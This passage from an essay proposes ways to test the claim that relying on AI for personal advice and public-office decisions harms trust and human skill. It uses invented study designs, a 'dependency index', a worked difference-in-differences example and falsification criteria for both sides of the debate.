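It will also be unclear in 2030 whether the panel was right. A forecast of 5% to 10% means that a catastrophe will probably not happen, so the absence of one would not settle the question. If democracy declines, people will disagree about whether delegation to AI was the cause.

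### Turning the prediction into a test

Almost no result could refute the claim that "AI will damage trust", because its defenders can always say the damage will come later or is happening elsewhere. A testable version has to specify six things before anyone collects data. These two examples are invented.

| | Relationships | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Couples who live together and have not used chatbots for personal advice | Benefits offices in one country |
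| Kind of decision | What to do after a serious quarrel | Whom to investigate for fraud |
| Measure | Share of quarrels that both partners say they have made up within a month | Claimants' trust in the office, from 0 to 100 |
| Baseline | Similar couples who are not offered a chatbot | Similar offices that don't adopt AI |
| Date | Two years after the offer | December 2029 |
| Change that would count | A fall of 5 percentage points relative to the baseline | A fall of 3 points relative to the baseline |

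Making up after quarrels is only one measure of a relationship. Researchers could also ask people to name everyone with whom they discussed something important in the past six months, and see whether the list gets shorter. At work, they could count how often colleagues ask each other for help. They should count questions of judgement separately, because an officer who no longer asks "does this claim look right to you?" may be losing a check on her work. For quarrels, researchers need to ask both partners, since one may think the quarrel is over when the other doesn't. They should leave out violent relationships, where making up may be the worse outcome.

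For institutions, the share of decisions that judges reverse on appeal is easy to find but hard to interpret. A fall could mean that an office makes fewer mistakes or that claimants can no longer show what went wrong. To find out which, independent officers could decide a random sample of cases again, including cases nobody appealed, and check how many of the wrong decisions the office had already corrected.

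The time taken to correct an error should be measured from the first wrong decision to the last repayment. By that measure, correcting Robodebt will have taken 13 years, even though the government stopped using the method after about four. Surveys of trust should include people whose claims failed, and ask respondents whether they accept the office's right to decide as well as whether they liked the result.

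### The dependency index

Measuring how well staff perform when the AI is withdrawn needs the most planning. Šucha calls the gap between their scores with and without AI a "dependency index".

The gap can mislead if an office reports it alone. Suppose officers judge 90 of 100 test files correctly with AI and 80 without it, a gap of 10. If better software raises the assisted score to 98 while the unaided score stays at 80, the gap grows to 18 although nobody has lost skill. If the software and the assisted score stay the same while the unaided score falls to 72, the gap is also 18, but the officers have become worse at judging files on their own. The office should therefore publish both scores. It should also separately report the scores of staff who joined after the software arrived, because experienced colleagues could keep the average high for years.

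Šucha's index would measure the combined effect of all the AI systems in an office. The EU's AI Act assesses systems one at a time, which Šucha compares to testing each source of pollution alone and never measuring the total. So on test days, an office would have to switch off the tools that summarise files and draft letters as well as the fraud software.

Some of the judgement Šucha most wants to protect, such as knowing which groups will quietly block a policy, would be hard to test this way. A ministry might have to ask experienced officials to mark work done without AI on realistic problems, and the officials might disagree about the marks.

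### A worked comparison

Suppose researchers measure claimants' trust in two groups of benefits offices, before one group adopts AI and again two years later.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices that adopt AI | 62 | 57 | −5 |
| Offices that do not | 61 | 59 | −2 |
| Estimated effect of AI | | | −3 |

Trust fell by 5 points in the offices with AI, but it also fell by 2 points in the other offices, perhaps because of a cut in benefits. The estimated effect of AI is therefore minus 3 points, instead of the minus 5 we would get by looking only at the offices with AI.

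This estimate assumes that trust would have fallen by 2 points in both groups if nobody had adopted AI. That could easily be wrong, because offices often buy software when they are overloaded, and long waits reduce trust with or without AI. Figures from earlier years would help. If trust in the adopting offices was already falling by 3 points more every two years than in the other offices, AI may have had no effect. The best protection against this error is for the government to choose at random which offices get the system first.

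Chance could also produce a difference of this size. If changes in trust vary across offices with a standard deviation of about 6 points, a study with 20 offices in each group would show only that the effect was probably between −6.8 and +0.8 points. With 100 offices in each group, the range would narrow to between −4.7 and −1.3. Surveying more claimants at the same 40 offices would help much less, because claimants at one office share the same managers and queues.

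Even a large randomised study could mislead in other ways:

- Claimants at offices without AI may read about scandals at the others and lose trust too, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.
- Staff at those offices may use chatbots without telling anyone.
- People who gave up on claiming may not answer the survey, although they may trust the office least.
- Two years may be too short for officers to lose their skills.
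- Trust may fall because claimants have correctly noticed that the office makes mistakes.

Researchers studying couples can offer free chatbot access to a random half of them, since they can't forbid the other half to use chatbots for two years. Suppose 60% of the people offered access use a chatbot for personal advice, compared with 40% of the others, and those offered access end up with an average of 0.1 fewer confidants. The offer changed the behaviour of only about one person in five, so the estimated loss for those people is 0.1 divided by 0.2, or half a confidant each. This calculation assumes that the offer affects friendships only by getting people to use the chatbot for advice.

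### Results that would count against each side

Both sides should say beforehand which results would change their minds. The thresholds here are only illustrations. The strong version of the prediction, in which the harm is general and hard to reverse, would be in trouble if large studies in several fields found any of the following:

- As AI systems improve, people and offices don't let them settle a larger share of important decisions.
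- People who use AI more keep as many confidants, ask colleagues for as much help with difficult judgements, and do as much of the work themselves.
- Some of that contact or practice disappears, but couples make up as often as before, staff do as well without AI, and claimants trust the office as much.
- Damage does appear, but at least 90% of it is gone within two years of someone noticing it.

A study that finds no clear effect counts against the prediction only if it could have detected one. With 100 offices in each group, an estimate of zero would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.7 points, which would rule out a fall of 3 points. With 20 offices in each group, the margin would be 3.8 points, so a fall of 3 points would still be possible.

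The view that human oversight is enough should face equally specific tests. These results would count against it, provided that the reviewers had enough time, training and authority to do the job properly:

- Reviewers miss more than half of the serious errors that researchers have hidden among their cases.
- More than a tenth of wrong decisions remain uncorrected after six months, including decisions that nobody appealed.
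- The unaided score of the staff who act as reviewers falls by 10 points or more in three years.
- Claimants' trust falls by at least 3 points relative to similar offices, even though the office's appeals system works.

If reviewers fail because they had three minutes per file, their failure shows only that bad oversight doesn't work, which hardly anyone disputes. But if nearly every office gives its reviewers so little time, oversight as organisations practise it is not enough, even if a better version would be.

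Even if oversight worked well in courts and benefits offices, private life would also remain untested, because nobody reviews the advice a chatbot gives someone about her marriage. If couples who used chatbots reconciled less often, oversight would not be enough to prevent the damage.
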